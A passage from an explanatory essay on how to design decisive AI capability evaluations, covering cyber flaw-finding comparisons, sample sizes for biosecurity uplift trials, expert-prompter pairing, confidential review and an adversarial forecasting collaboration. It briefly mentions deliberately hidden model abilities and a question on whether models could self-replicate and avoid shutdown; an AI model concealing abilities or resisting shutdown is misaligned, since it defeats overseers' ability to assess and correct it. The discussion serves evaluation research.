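| Total cost per flaw found | $1,625 | $1,750 |

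Model A found twice as many flaws as model B, but B's reports were correct twice as often, and the cost per flaw was nearly the same. Supporters of either model could claim that it won, so the organisers have to name the main measure in advance. A rich attacker may care most about the number of flaws found, while a volunteer who maintains software in their spare time may care more about false alarms.

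This test would show which model finds more flaws in this code with this budget and these scaffolds. Running it again at ten times the budget would show whether the ranking holds. The test would not cover exploits, which need their own test. The organisers also couldn't run it on a restricted model unless the developer gave them access.

### A laboratory trial that could detect a doubling

In the 2025 trial, 6.6% of the people with only the internet completed the core tasks. To find out whether a model doubles that to 13.2%, researchers need enough people in each group to tell the two rates apart. The usual formula is

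n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132:

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 318

So the trial needs roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the 76 and 77 in 2025. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, is stricter when few people succeed and would require closer to 350 per group. Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as failures, so the 6.6% already includes them and the researchers wouldn't have to recruit extra people.

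Vaccaro and colleagues would ask for more. They argue that missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm, so a trial should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone. What that effect is makes an enormous difference to the size of the trial:

| Success rate with the model, if 6.6% succeed without it | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
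|---|---|---|
| 9.4% (1.42 times, the 2025 trial's pooled estimate for a typical task) | about 1,500 | about 2,500 |
| 13.2% (a doubling) | 318 | 526 |
| 21.6% (15 percentage points higher) | 81 | 134 |
| 33% (five times) | 32 | 53 |

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and the 2025 trial was big enough to detect an effect that large. In a post for METR, Righetti gave a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and the trial had nearly an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large. Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on how much extra risk people are willing to overlook, which can't be decided by statistics.

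The larger trial would also make a null result more useful. If 21 people in each group succeeded, the 95% interval for U would run from about 0.56 to 1.79, which rules out a doubling. The 2025 trial's interval reached 2.62, too wide to rule that out. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to set such a limit in advance and test whether the effect falls within it (an equivalence test), instead of reporting "no significant difference" and letting readers take that as proof of safety.

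A trial needs fewer participants to reach the same statistical power when success is more common. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, at which about 75 people per group would have been enough. If a longer trial raised the unaided success rate to 20%, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But that trial would measure how much a model helps a more patient attacker, which may differ from how much it helps a less patient one.

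If 640 people each attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. At $25 an hour, their pay would come to $2.5 million, not counting staff, space and materials. That is a lot for a university but not for the developers, since Anthropic committed up to 40 times as much in model use to Project Glasswing. The trial would settle the question only for novices using that year's models.

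### Pairing experts with people who know models

Disputes about elicitation are often about who did the testing, and a virologist and a skilled prompter can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the prompter draws out a dangerous ability 80% of the time but recognises it only 40% of the time, while the virologist draws it out 30% of the time and recognises it 90% of the time. If the two steps are independent, the prompter alone finds the ability 32% of the time and the virologist alone 27%. If the prompter draws it out and the virologist checks the results, they find it 72% of the time. When the pair finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall to 28% of what they were, compared with 73% if only the virologist had tried.

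These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A developer could measure them by first hiding an ability in a model, as *The Elicitation Game* did, so that the organisers know what there is to find. The developer would then give pairs and individuals the same model and the same number of hours.

Vaccaro and colleagues offer another check on whether people are getting the most out of a model. They divide the performance of people with the model by the performance of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher:

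S = (people with the model) / max(people alone, model alone)

On the molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored about half as high as the models alone, so S was about 0.5. A value that low means the users are leaving much of the model's ability unused, so training them or giving them a better partner might raise the uplift a lot. If S is well above 1, people are already adding to what the model can do alone.

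Pairs that include a virologist are best at testing a claim that a model lacks an ability. If a pair gets the model to show the ability, others can use the full transcripts to check how much of the answer came from the virologist rather than the model.

### Evidence that the public can't see

Some of the evidence that would settle these disputes is too dangerous to publish, or too valuable to competitors. The alternative is confidential review, in which outsiders see all the evidence and publish only their conclusions. In the 2025 trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security authorised publication after weighing the ethical risks.

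Review works better if it starts before the results exist. Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes such as AISI to keep a secure register where researchers would file their plans, and independent experts would check the methods before the researchers collected any data. The public wouldn't see the hazardous details, but it would know that nobody had changed the definition of success afterwards.

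Developers have begun to write outside review into their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on redactions and on outside reviewers' selection, timing and access. However, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, so the company can change the terms.

The outcome of a review depends heavily on how the reviewers are chosen. Suppose 30% of qualified experts would reject a developer's argument. A developer that appoints one expert at random gets approval 70% of the time, but a developer that knows the experts' views can always choose one who will approve. If critics instead pick three experts at random, and the three work independently, all of them approve only 34% of the time. Reviewers should also publish how much they disagreed, because readers can learn from a split verdict that the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR found much of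 Anthropic's hidden evidence ambiguous.

Confidential review can settle whether a test took place as described and whether the private evidence matches the public summary. Embedded evaluators could do the same continuously. But neither arrangement helps readers who distrust the reviewers, or who would interpret the evidence differently if they could see it.

### What happened when opponents worked together

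Critics and developers could also design tests together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at such an adversarial collaboration, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

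The sceptics and the concerned participants argued about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other side's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these shifts overstate how much the two groups persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy responses to AI as the reason.

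Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. So the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring them closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

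That is partly because the sceptics were so sure METR wouldn't find these abilities. If it did, the median sceptic's estimated chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, someone with those estimates would go down only to 0.09%. Finding them would also leave the sceptics far below the concerned group. The two sides disagreed about how quickly AI would become powerful and how well society would respond, and a finding about models in 2030 can't settle either.

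For each group, the most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the sceptics and prominent AI alignment researchers for the concerned group. Sceptics would therefore probably give more weight to an evaluator's finding if people they already trusted had helped to design the test.

Scientists in other fields who have collaborated with opponents report mixed results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The hacking dispute could easily end that way, with the model mattering more for exploits and the scaffold more for finding flaws.

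Disputes about a single model should be easier to settle than disputes about the rest of the century, because the model can be tested this year. People may also be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One of the sceptics thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".
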